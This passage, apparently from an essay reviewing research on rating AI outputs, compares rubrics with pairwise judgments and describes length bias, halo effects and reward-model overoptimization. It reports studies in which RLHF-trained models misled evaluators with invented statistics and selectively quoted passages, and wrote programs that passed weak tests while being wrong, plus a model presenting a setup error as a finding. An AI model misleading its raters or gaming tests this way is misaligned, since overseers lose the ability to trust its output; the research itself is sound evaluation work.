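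Assigning causes takes judgment, and the three researchers who did it agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6. Researchers can also miss the same errors that raters miss. Still, the results make it hard to attribute most disagreement to carelessness. Some of the disagreements in MultiPref were about whether and how a model should refuse a request, and people differ on what is harmful.

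Training a reward model on the majority's choice leaves out these differences. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5. When raters agreed on a winner, the model scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average. When raters disagreed, the gap was still 1.22 points, so the model often separated answers almost as widely when the choice was a matter of taste.

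How well a model could predict the majority's choice also depends on how disagreement is spread over the pairs. Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement between their experts as a practical upper limit, which would be right if experts were unanimous about some pairs and split evenly on all the others. But if 83% of experts preferred the same report in every pair, two experts would still agree about 71% of the time, while a model that always chose the more popular report would match the majority of three experts about 92% of the time. Knowing which case applies would require more raters per pair.

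### Agreement on a narrower question

A rubric can make raters agree by taking a decision away from them. If a criterion says that an answer about necklaces should be under 100 words, raters will agree on whether an answer meets it, even if they still disagree about how long a good answer should be. A company may have good reasons to set such a standard, but it can't then use the raters' agreement as evidence of what users want.

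A rubric can also raise agreement by leaving out whatever is hard to judge. Suppose someone deleted every criterion with an alpha below 0.67, a common minimum, from the rubric for the spider-bite task. The rubric would still cover whether students mentioned most of the listed treatments, because raters agreed closely about those, but not whether they identified the most likely diagnosis (0.35) or argued coherently (0.37). Agreement would rise, but a student could get full marks with the wrong diagnosis.

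Raters would agree perfectly on two of the remaining criteria, apparently because every student got the same mark. These criteria would make the rubric look more reliable without helping to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

A developer comparing two rubrics should check what each leaves out before choosing the one with higher agreement. The narrower rubric may be better if it leaves out a vague criterion that raters understood in different ways, but it is worse if the criterion was hard to judge because it required expertise.

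If two raters disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, and that question has a right answer, one of them must be wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their rate of disagreement. HealthBench's physicians disagreed in about 22% of cases. If all those cases had a right answer, the physicians were wrong at least 11% of the time on average. If the cases were questions of taste, the same disagreement might involve no errors.

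High agreement puts no similar limit on errors. The ten lay raters, for example, all chose the wrong ibuprofen answer. Baumartz and colleagues found that, on 91 of 103 measures, at least one combination of model and instructions could replace a human rater without lowering agreement. But they point out that a model more accurate than the human raters would lower agreement, just as the doctor did on the lay panel.

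## What experts notice that rubrics leave out

To find out whether holistic judgment or a rubric misses something, researchers need a standard of quality that comes from neither. If they define the better document as the one experts prefer, holistic judgment is right by definition, and the same is true of the rubric if they define it as the one with more rubric points. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in their study of lawyers by building differences in quality into the documents before anyone rated them.

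### Thirty legal tasks

The tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey compiled to resemble the work of large US law firms. One task is to revise a contract clause on who covers certain losses so that it favors the client. Another is to draft questions for potential jurors. Legal experts wrote a separate rubric for each task, with between 2 and 26 criteria, and other legal experts reviewed it. Some criteria award points for structure, style and substance, and others deduct points for faults such as made-up facts or irrelevant material.

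Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents. Its instructions set a target of "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" for six qualities at once: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. It wrote 50 versions at each level for each task. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience thought the resulting differences looked like those one might see in junior lawyers' work. The researchers kept the differences small so that the documents would not be too easy to compare. In a test of these levels, GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent document to the good one in only 69 of 100 pairs.

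The 51 lawyers had between 3 and 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. They switched methods between tasks and never used both on the same task. Under the rubric method, a lawyer scored three documents, one from each level. Under the comparison method, the lawyer saw three such documents in pairs and picked the better one in each pair, with no ties allowed.

| | Comparing documents | Scoring by rubric |
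|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that favored the document meant to be better | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks where pooled judgments put good above intermediate | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks where pooled judgments put excellent above good | 83% | 53% |
| Tasks where pooled judgments put excellent above intermediate | 97% | 57% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

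The rank correlation is 1 when the pooled ranking of the three levels matches the intended order, 0.5 when two neighboring levels are swapped, and −1 when the order is reversed. Random orderings would average 0, so the rubrics' 0.150 is only a little better than chance.

Ranking three documents takes either three comparisons or three rubric scores, and comparing took less than half as long. With six documents, comparing would no longer be faster. At the lawyers' median pace, comparing all 15 pairs would take about 29 minutes and scoring all six documents about 28, although researchers can compare only some of the pairs.

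### How 67% accuracy produces a good ranking

A lawyer comparing two documents picked the intended winner only two times in three. The ranking is much better than that because it pools many lawyers' choices. The 30 tasks each have three pairs of levels, which makes 90 pairs in all, and the 1,530 comparisons work out at 17 for each. If every choice has a 0.669 chance of being right and the lawyers' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least 9 of 17 choices are right is

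Σ (k from 9 to 17) C(17, k) × 0.669^k × 0.331^(17−k) ≈ 0.93

where C(17, k) is the number of ways to pick k choices out of 17. The pooled comparisons actually put the two levels in the right order 91% of the time, averaged over the three kinds of pair. The researchers pooled the choices with the Bradley-Terry model and not by majority vote, but with so few levels the two should usually agree.

The calculation would be too optimistic if lawyers tended to make the same mistakes on the same tasks, but that would also make them agree with each other more often. Two lawyers who were each right 66.9% of the time, independently, would favor the same level in 0.669² + 0.331², or 55.7%, of cases. They actually agreed in 55.3%, so there is little sign that their mistakes clustered on the same tasks.

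Agreement of 55.3% would look very poor in a reliability study, but agreement is unusually hard to achieve here because two lawyers working on the same task generally read different versions of the documents. A lawyer's choice matched that of the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time.

The rubric scores looked more reliable. In the 206 cases where more than one lawyer scored the same document, inter-rater reliability was moderate, at 0.442, though this can't be compared directly with the 55.3%. But the scores had little to do with the level each document was meant to have.

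### Why more raters would not repair the rubrics

Averaging scores across raters reduces the mistakes that differ between raters, but not the ones they share. Lawyers who apply the same rubric share its flaws. As more of them score the documents, their average scores approach the ranking that follows from the rubric, whether or not that ranking is the intended one.

Suppose that on half of the tasks, rubric scores rank the better of two documents higher 62% of the time. On the other half, the rubric leaves out what makes that document better, and the scores rank it higher only 46% of the time. The overall accuracy is 54%, about the same as in the lawyers' study. With 17 judgments per pair, a majority vote would be right about 85% of the time on the first group of tasks and 37% on the second. With 301 judgments, it would be right almost always on the first group but only about 8% of the time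 on the second. Adding raters would therefore make the rankings in the second group more consistent but less accurate.

The real rubrics' performance also varied by type of task. Their pooled scores had an average rank correlation with the intended order of 0.429 on litigation tasks and −0.094 on transactional tasks, such as drafting a checklist for the sale of a company's stock.

The marks on individual criteria show where the information was lost. Yang and colleagues compared the marks of documents from different levels on each criterion that awards points. In about three-quarters of these comparisons, both documents got the same points. Likewise, the first two criteria of the ibuprofen rubric can't help anyone choose between the answers, because both answers meet them. When the marks differed, the better document got more points only slightly more often than the worse one. Excellent documents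 got more points than good ones in 13.3% of comparisons and fewer in 11.1%.

Total scores varied widely, so this was not because every document got nearly full marks. But much of the variation was unrelated to the intended levels. Removing the deductions barely improved the lawyers' rubric rankings, so the deductions don't explain this either.

The researchers checked five of the rubrics, with 84 criteria in all, and found that 80% of the criteria matched one of the six qualities that Claude had been told to vary. Most of the matching criteria concerned completeness. These criteria typically test whether a document covers a required point, which an intermediate document may do as well as an excellent one. The rubrics were probably much less useful for judging whether a lawyer had taken a sensible position or dealt well with an ambiguous clause.

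Model graders also did better with comparisons, partly for a different reason. As the intended level rose, GPT-5.4 awarded more points on average (9.4, 9.9 and 10.3) but also deducted more (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0), so the totals were almost flat (7.5, 7.6 and 7.3). A longer document may give a grader more to find fault with. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's pooled scores put excellent above intermediate in 83% of tasks instead of 37%.

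All eight model graders tested matched the intended order more often when making comparisons than when using the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 matched it in 89.0% of its comparisons, against 66.9% for the lawyers, but only 46.5% of the time with the rubrics. This doesn't mean Claude is a better judge of legal work than the lawyers, because there was a much easier way to find the intended winner.

### The longer document nearly always won

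In 99.3% of the pairs, the document meant to be better was also longer. Excellent documents were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Someone who knew no law and always chose the longer document would have beaten every lawyer and every model in the study. The lawyers clearly didn't follow that rule, but length may still have influenced them.

To find out, Yang and colleagues brought back twelve of the lawyers, who made 300 new judgments on pairs they had already judged. The excellent document in each pair stayed the same, but Claude wrote a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent one by about as much as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,200, the new version would have about 2,800.

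| Comparison | Judgments | Preferred excellent when it was longer | Preferred excellent when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

After the change, the lawyers chose the supposedly weaker document more often than not. To estimate how much of their original preference went with length, the researchers used a simple model. Let L be the advantage a document gets from being longer and Q the excellent document's advantage from everything else. Then

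0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Subtracting one from the other gives L = 0.133, which leaves Q = 0.070. The lawyers preferred excellent documents 20.3 percentage points more often than chance, and length accounts for 13.3 of those points, or about 66%. This estimate is rough because there were only twelve lawyers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

The model assumes that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. It also assumes that only length changed, which is harder to believe, since Claude could hardly add hundreds of words without adding some content. If the additions improved the document, 66% overstates the effect of length alone, and if they were padding that made it worse, 66% understates it. The experiment also can't show how much of the length effect is bias.

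If the lawyers had weighed length closely in the original comparisons, they should have picked the intended winner more often when it was much longer. They picked it 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in word count, 70.7% in the third quarter, and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest difference. They may have responded to which document was longer and not to how much longer it was. Other surface features also mattered somewhat. Using only features such as length, readability, and the number of headings and list items, a statistical model predicted the lawyers' choices with a score of 0.67 and those of the small model grader GPT-5.4-mini with a score of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

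In the worst case for holistic judgment, where the whole length effect is bias, the lawyers would keep only a third of their advantage over chance, and their accuracy would fall from 66.9% to about 56%. The majority of seventeen such judgments would be correct about 69% of the time instead of 93%. A single comparison would then have an accuracy close to the rubrics' 54.2%, although part of that figure may also depend on length, since nobody repeated the length experiment with rubric scores. The study gives good evidence that comparing documents recovered the intended order better than these rubrics did, but considerably weaker evidence that the lawyers recognized better legal work.

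### Tacit expertise, easier comparison or poor rubrics

Yang and colleagues discuss three possible reasons for the rest of the advantage. Experienced lawyers may recognize qualities, such as persuasive force, that nobody managed to write into a rubric. Comparing two documents may be easier than scoring one, or these particular rubrics may have been badly suited to the differences between the documents.

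The most experienced lawyers gained the least from setting the rubric aside, which suggests that tacit expertise was not the main reason. The table shows how often single judgments favored the intended winner.

| Years of experience | Lawyers | Comparing | Rubric | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% | 64.9% | 9.7 |
| 4–7 | 14 | 74.3% | 55.5% | 18.7 |
| 8–11 | 15 | 67.5% | 55.5% | 12.0 |
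| 12–15 | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% | 17.2 |
| 16–19 | 3 | 63.7% | 55.0% | 8.6 |
| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% | 50.6% | 5.0 |

The groups are small, and on the study's other measure, rank correlation, the three least experienced lawyers had the smallest gap. Under the tacit-expertise explanation, the advantage of comparing should grow steadily with experience, but it doesn't on either measure.

The bottom row may also mean that the senior lawyers had the tacit expertise and lost marks for using it. The "right" order in this study is only the order Claude was told to aim for, so a partner with 25 years of practice who prefers the shorter "good" memo to the longer "excellent" one may be right about what the client needs. Something similar happened to the experienced doctors who asked fewer questions than the checklist required. To test this, other senior lawyers could study the disputed pairs at length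 without knowing which document was meant to be better.

The idea that comparison is easier fits the results better, because it predicts an advantage for all kinds of raters, and both junior lawyers and model graders had one. The best-understood benefit of comparison, described by Thurstone's model, is that a rater's strictness affects both documents and cancels out. But the rubric method shared some of this benefit, since each lawyer scored all three documents for a task. Seeing the documents side by side must therefore have helped in some other way, perhaps by drawing attention to what one contained and the other lacked. Careful reading also seems to have helped. In the slower half of the evaluations, comparisons favored the intended winner 70.8% of the time, against 64.9% in the faster half. The rubric scores hardly differed, at 54.4% and 53.7%.

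The many tied criteria and the poor results on transactional tasks suggest that the rubrics were the problem, even though legal experts had written and reviewed them for a commercial benchmark. A rubric that separates usable documents from unusable ones may be of little help in ranking three usable ones. Yang and colleagues have released the documents and the lawyers' judgments, so other researchers can test whether new rubrics do better.

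Two more groups of lawyers would help separate these explanations. One would give each document an overall score without a rubric, and the other would compare documents using the rubric. If the first group did well, the rubrics would be the likely problem. If only the lawyers who compared documents did well, with or without a rubric, comparing would matter most. Until someone runs that study, the ease of comparing documents and unsuitable rubrics explain the results at least as well as tacit expertise does.

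The study also varied all six qualities together, while a real memo may be thorough but unclear. When the researchers produced documents with more uneven qualities, GPT-5.4 still did better by comparing them (58%) than by using the rubrics (45%), but no lawyers judged those documents.

### What a better rubric can do

If poor rubrics are part of the problem, better ones should help. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with model graders. It used 1,147 pairs of AI answers, chosen from existing collections of human preferences because they were hard to judge. In some pairs, the answer people had rejected was at least one and a half times as long as the other, had neater formatting or sounded more confident. In others, reasoning that looked sound contained errors.

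Human annotators wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each request. They didn't see the two answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the winner. They included requirements that the request only implied. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs places to rest and routes without obstacles. Two annotators worked separately, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping the criteria on which the two agreed.

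The researchers then varied the rubric available to the graders. Without a rubric, most reward models and model graders picked the answer people preferred only 40 to 50% of the time. Systems that wrote their own criteria before judging reached about 58%. Accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher with the human rubrics than with the models' own. The models were good at checking explicit instructions but often failed to infer the unstated requirements that human annotators had included in their rubrics.

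Giving the graders more computation when they judged did not close the gap. Their results kept improving with human rubrics, but the gains shrank rapidly when they used their own rubrics. Much as with the lawyers, this is because applying an incomplete list more thoroughly does not add the missing items.

These results seem to contradict the lawyers' study, since here graders did better with rubrics than without them. Some of the difference comes from how the pairs were chosen. In the lawyers' study, the longer document was almost always the intended winner, so a rater influenced by length would look accurate. *RubricBench* deliberately includes many pairs in which length, formatting or tone favors the worse answer, so a rater influenced by them would often choose wrongly. Scores below 50%, which are worse than guessing, are a sign of this. Neither collection shows how often appearance matches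 quality in ordinary AI answers, and a developer would need to know that before choosing a method.

The human rubrics also weaken the argument from tacit knowledge a little. When asked what a good answer needs, people can often state an unspoken requirement even before they have read an answer. A requirement can be missing from a rubric because the author didn't think of it or left the writing to a model, rather than because it can't be put into words.

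Unlike a model grader, a human expert may well notice a fault that the rubric omits, but have nowhere to record it. The doctor in the ibuprofen example would have to give answer B full marks while knowing that its advice was dangerous. One easy remedy is to let raters add an overall verdict or a comment, and to look closely at every case where either conflicts with the score.

### Grading AI work by an employer's standard

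None of the six models that Hong tested on Epoch AI's own work in November 2026 met the standard for its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. Epoch had a written standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score in an earlier round, in October, was the share of rubric items that a model's work met, and that the items were those on which Epoch would evaluate a human employee. The tests therefore show that a model can lead on benchmarks and still do unacceptable work, but not that an overall verdict finds more than a rubric.

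The tasks were also unlike those in most benchmarks. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in the October round, across five areas that included graphic design and research planning. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding, and worst on tasks that called for broader judgment.

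Some of the faults would be easy to miss without knowledge of the field. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. If a rubric for this task had the criterion "identifies the main findings", a grader who did not understand the experiment might mark it as met. An expert would see that the finding resulted from a mistake in the setup.

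Epoch also interprets rubric totals strictly. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, which Hong and colleagues treat as a failure. A person who had handed in any of that work would have had it rejected or sent back for changes. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave a task to AI, so success on easy items can't make up for failure on a hard one. The models often suggested promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

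## Which method is more easily fooled by a persuasive wrong answer?

Many raters know less about the subject than the experts at Epoch AI, have only a few minutes per answer, and read text that sounds confident. A rubric may not reliably protect these raters, even though someone who has to mark an answer as correct or incorrect can't simply reward whatever reads best. In several experiments, researchers asked people specifically about correctness, factual errors or logic, and wrong answers still got past them.

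### Three minutes to judge an argument

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge the outputs of AI models before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered reading questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), choosing one of two answers to each question and arguing for it. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, saw the passage, the question and the argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right and earned $3 for a right decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

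In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program solved a problem. They could write and run their own tests. Those who said they were certain earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong, while those who said they were unsure earned $2. This discouraged them from admitting doubt, because guessing at random and claiming to be certain would earn $5 on average.

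In effect, the evaluators used a rubric with a single criterion, "is correct". They were not asked which output they liked or how good it was overall.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, with a task-specific reward and with a general reward. The first came from a reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments, and the second came from one trained on votes from the Arena website.

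| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| The same, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All judgments that were mistaken, before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| The same, after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The top two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions doesn't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

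The reading evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. But most adults would need about a quarter of an hour to read a 3,700-word passage. The evaluators needed to check the answer against the passage, and the time limit pushed them toward judging how convincing the argument sounded.

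The evaluators' comments suggest how the trained model misled them. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers were often easy to see through. Some relied on irrelevant evidence, and others supported one answer at the start and the other by the end. After training, the arguments were more consistent, their fallacies were subtler, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access journals because of statistics the model had made up. The model also quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so looking up the quotation wouldn't necessarily have exposed the error.

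The programmers checked something outside the text by running tests, but the tests were too easy. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers imitated this by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The trained model then produced wrong programs that also passed tests it had never seen. One passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. It would have passed four tests drawn at random from the dataset only about once in 200 tries (0.268^4 ≈ 0.005). The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which made evaluators more dependent on their tests.

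### A flaw in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the study's reading experiment. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training was given passages cut so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from them. Training could therefore make the model more persuasive but had little chance of making it more accurate.

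Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward, but supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, although they found that the model had also received about 35% of the programming prompts in shortened form. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't read everything either, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

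This criticism matters a great deal for whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but less for how raters cope with a persuasive wrong answer. The evaluators accepted most of the trained reading model's wrong answers, even with the passage in front of them. The faulty training rewarded persuasiveness and hardly ever truth, so the results show how far such a model can mislead people, but not how often a typical one will.

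### Confident wording hides factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to check AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for seven kinds of error, including factual errors. The instructions were to judge each kind separately and to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The crowdworkers didn't know that the researchers had told the models to write some answers hesitantly and others assertively. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

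| Style the researchers asked for | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| No particular style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Hesitant answers may have contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The exact gaps are uncertain, since the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers per style and knew what they were testing. Still, crowdworkers seem to have missed most of the factual errors even in answers with no particular style.

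The crowdworkers may not have looked things up, even though they were told to. They received £0.60 per pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

People giving overall ratings were no better at catching factual errors. In another part of the study, a separate group scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Their scores fell sharply when an answer refused a reasonable request, but much less when it contained a factual error. However, the researchers relied on other crowdworkers to identify the errors, and if those crowdworkers missed many, the analysis would understate how much factual errors affected the scores.

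### The halo effect

Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which raters' first impressions of an answer influence their marks on each criterion. One of their quality checks supports this. They showed crowdworkers some answers that the model had written to a different request, which made the answers irrelevant without changing whether their facts were true. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers down for relevance but also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions.

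Raters did not mark the answers down for repetition or formatting. A rater can see repetition on the page but has to work to find out whether a claim is true. The overall impression may most influence scores on criteria that the rater hasn't properly checked.

The halo effect can also lead a rater using a rubric to accept a wrong answer. An assertive answer seems competent, so the rater assumes its facts are right and marks "contains no factual errors" as met. A simpler explanation for the same mark is that people more readily believe a claim stated confidently, whatever they think of the rest of the answer.

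Going through a list of errors before rating changed crowdworkers' overall scores, which followed the errors they marked more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list. The list may have drawn their attention to problems they would otherwise have ignored. But a halo effect, in which one judgment influences another, would produce the same pattern, because the same person marked the errors and gave the overall score.

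Academic experience doesn't necessarily prevent raters from being fooled by a persuasive wrong answer. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three researchers evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds. In the first round, they scored each answer on many separate criteria but often confused them, for example treating correctness as depth or relevance as consistency. Their scores seemed to reflect a few general impressions. They tended to reward long answers with many references, even when the references were poor or unrelated to the topic.

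By the third round, the evaluators only had to report errors, and the requests contained traps. One concerned a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini's answer said the charter didn't exist but listed changes anyway, based on other documents. None of the evaluators reported this as a problem. The study illustrates the halo effect but can't measure how common it is, because there were only three evaluators and members of the same team interpreted their comments.

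Irrelevant information can sway raters even when they judge by a narrow criterion. For *Label Over Logic?* (2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues gave 505 people a short introduction to logical fallacies and asked them to rate the logical accuracy of online comments from 1 to 5. The researchers varied only what they told participants about who wrote the comments. Comments with a fallacy averaged 3.35 when labeled as human-written, 2.53 when labeled as AI-written, and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label. Three model graders rated the same comments, and the labels made little difference to their scores.

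Developers can remove this bias by hiding who wrote each answer, as GDPval tried to do. Tone and length are harder to hide because they are part of the answer.

### Comparing answers magnifies irrelevant differences

Tone can sway model graders too, especially when they compare answers. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had a model grader judge pairs of answers, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts. The grader switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when it compared the two, but only 9% of the time when it scored them separately. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect.

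In a second test, the researchers told graders to compare or score answers only on whether they followed three formatting rules, such as using exactly three paragraphs. This criterion leaves little room for opinion. When both answers followed all the rules and differed only in style, graders that scored them gave identical scores 85 to 93% of the time. Graders that compared them called a tie only 2 to 7% of the time, although the instructions allowed ties.

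Tripathi and colleagues also changed answers that broke some of the rules so that they sounded more assertive. Graders that compared answers then became much worse at identifying the one that had followed the rules, particularly when the other had broken only one or two. Graders that scored answers separately were about as accurate as before. The researchers knew the right result in each case because a simple program had checked formatting, such as the number of paragraphs, which a confident tone doesn't affect.

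These results seem to contradict the lawyers' study, in which comparisons worked much better than rubric scores. But putting two answers side by side draws attention to whatever differs between them. That helps raters when the main difference is quality or something correlated with it, as length was in the lawyers' documents, but misleads them when the main difference is tone.

A grader that scores answers separately and gives most of them the same score is hard to sway with irrelevant differences, but it may also miss real ones. The experiment used four Llama and Qwen models that are now well behind the best, and it did not test whether reasoning before the verdict would help. It also had no human raters, so it can't show whether people are easier to mislead when they compare answers.

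### Criteria that make the rater check something

A rater can mark "is accurate" after doing nothing more than reading the answer. The criterion sounds factual, but in practice it often measures an impression. To mark "the cited page supports this claim", the rater has to open the page. Many criteria can be rewritten in this way:

| Criterion that a rater can mark from an impression | Criterion that requires a check |
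|---|---|
| Is medically accurate | A current drug reference supports each claim about taking the two drugs together |
| Cites credible sources | Each cited page exists and supports the sentence that cites it |
| The program works | The program passes a set of tests written in advance |
| The figures are right | The rater's own calculation gives the same result |

In the ibuprofen example, a lay rater would probably mark answer B as medically accurate. With the drug-reference criterion, the same rater would look for support for the claim that spacing the doses solves the problem and find none. The rater could catch the mistake without the doctor's knowledge, even if the rubric's author had not foreseen it.

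Experiments on advice also suggest that outside information matters, although they don't involve rating. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered reasoning questions, discussed some with an adviser, usually an AI model, and could then change their answers. Some AI advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one.

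When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable advisers 67% of the time and the unreliable ones 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they did not learn whom to trust, and followed the unreliable advisers 48% of the time and the reliable ones 38%. Raters who never find out which of their judgments were wrong may have the same difficulty, although they know they are supposed to look for faults. A developer could mix in answers with known errors and tell raters which errors they missed, but Jones and colleagues did not test this.

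The claim that raters are harder to fool when the criteria require them to check an answer is still largely an inference. The experiments show that human raters can miss errors even when the criterion names correctness, factual errors or logic, but they didn't measure how much better the same raters would do if they had to consult a source or run a full set of tests. The programming task comes closest, because the dataset's tests exposed errors that evaluators had missed. However, the tests caught those errors by definition, since the researchers counted a program as wrong if it failed any of them. Wen and colleagues say that evaluators giving more detailed forms of feedback might be harder to mislead, but leave the question open.

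RubricBench provides better evidence that specific criteria help model graders. But its human-written rubrics mostly stated what an answer needed to contain, and the study did not test whether adding an outside check helps further.

Holistic raters can also look things up. GDPval's experts, for example, had time to check a doubtful figure. A rubric can make the check mandatory and create a record of it by requiring the rater to copy the sentence from the source that supports a claim. Without such a record, a developer can't tell whether a rater looked something up.

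A check can still mislead if it is too easy to pass. The programmers' simple tests had this problem, and so does confirming that a quotation is genuine without asking whether it supports the answer. Checking also takes time, and a longer answer usually contains more claims to check. Some qualities can't be checked against an outside source, such as whether an explanation is easy to follow or a letter of condolence sounds kind. For these, the developer wants to measure the reader's impression.

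## What a model learns from unexplained preferences

When the doctor picks ibuprofen answer A over answer B, the training data record the two texts and the choice, but not the reason. A reward model has to infer the reason from patterns across thousands of such pairs. Like a rubric derived from verdicts, it may reward a feature that only correlates with quality, such as length, which is much easier to detect than a false claim about spacing the doses.

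This does little harm while the reward model scores answers like those the raters compared. But if longer answers score higher, RLHF makes the main model's answers longer, until they are longer than any the raters saw. At that point, longer answers may no longer tend to be better.

### When the score rises and quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far this can go. They had already seen trained models write very long answers where a short one would have been better. They needed more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model instead and defined its scores as true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained much smaller reward models on most of these labels.

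They then pursued the small models' scores in two ways. One was the reinforcement learning used in RLHF. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With both methods, the small model's score kept rising, while true quality rose at first, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in quality followed

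gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would usually write. The number α reflects how much the reward model helps at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors outweigh that benefit. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

If α were 0.8 and β were 0.2 (invented values), quality would peak at a gain of 0.8 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 would raise d to about 3.2 and lower the gain to about 0.5, even though the reward model would score the chosen answers higher.

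Gao and colleagues attribute most of this fall to systematic errors outside the range of the training data, such as a rule that longer is always better. They also show that if a score is true quality plus simple random noise, choosing high-scoring answers still improves quality, though by less than the score suggests. Random mistakes by raters would therefore not normally cause such a fall. More comparisons and larger reward models both helped. A penalty for moving too far from the original model, like the one used for InstructGPT, had the same effect as stopping training early.

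The experiment can't show what happens when raters are wrong, because the large model's verdicts were correct by definition. If raters accept persuasive wrong answers, as many of Wen and colleagues' evaluators did, a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still reward those answers.

Collecting more verdicts helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best quality they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the limit on quality by only about 40%. A developer who already has many verdicts might therefore gain more from finding out why raters chose as they did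 than from collecting more verdicts, though Aouad and colleagues did not test this.

### Raters who justified the answer they had rejected

The obvious way to find out is to ask the raters, and Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether their explanations can be trusted. The method comes from experiments on choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice that someone has switched the outcome of their choice. In the original experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces, then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They noticed 13% of the switches at the time.

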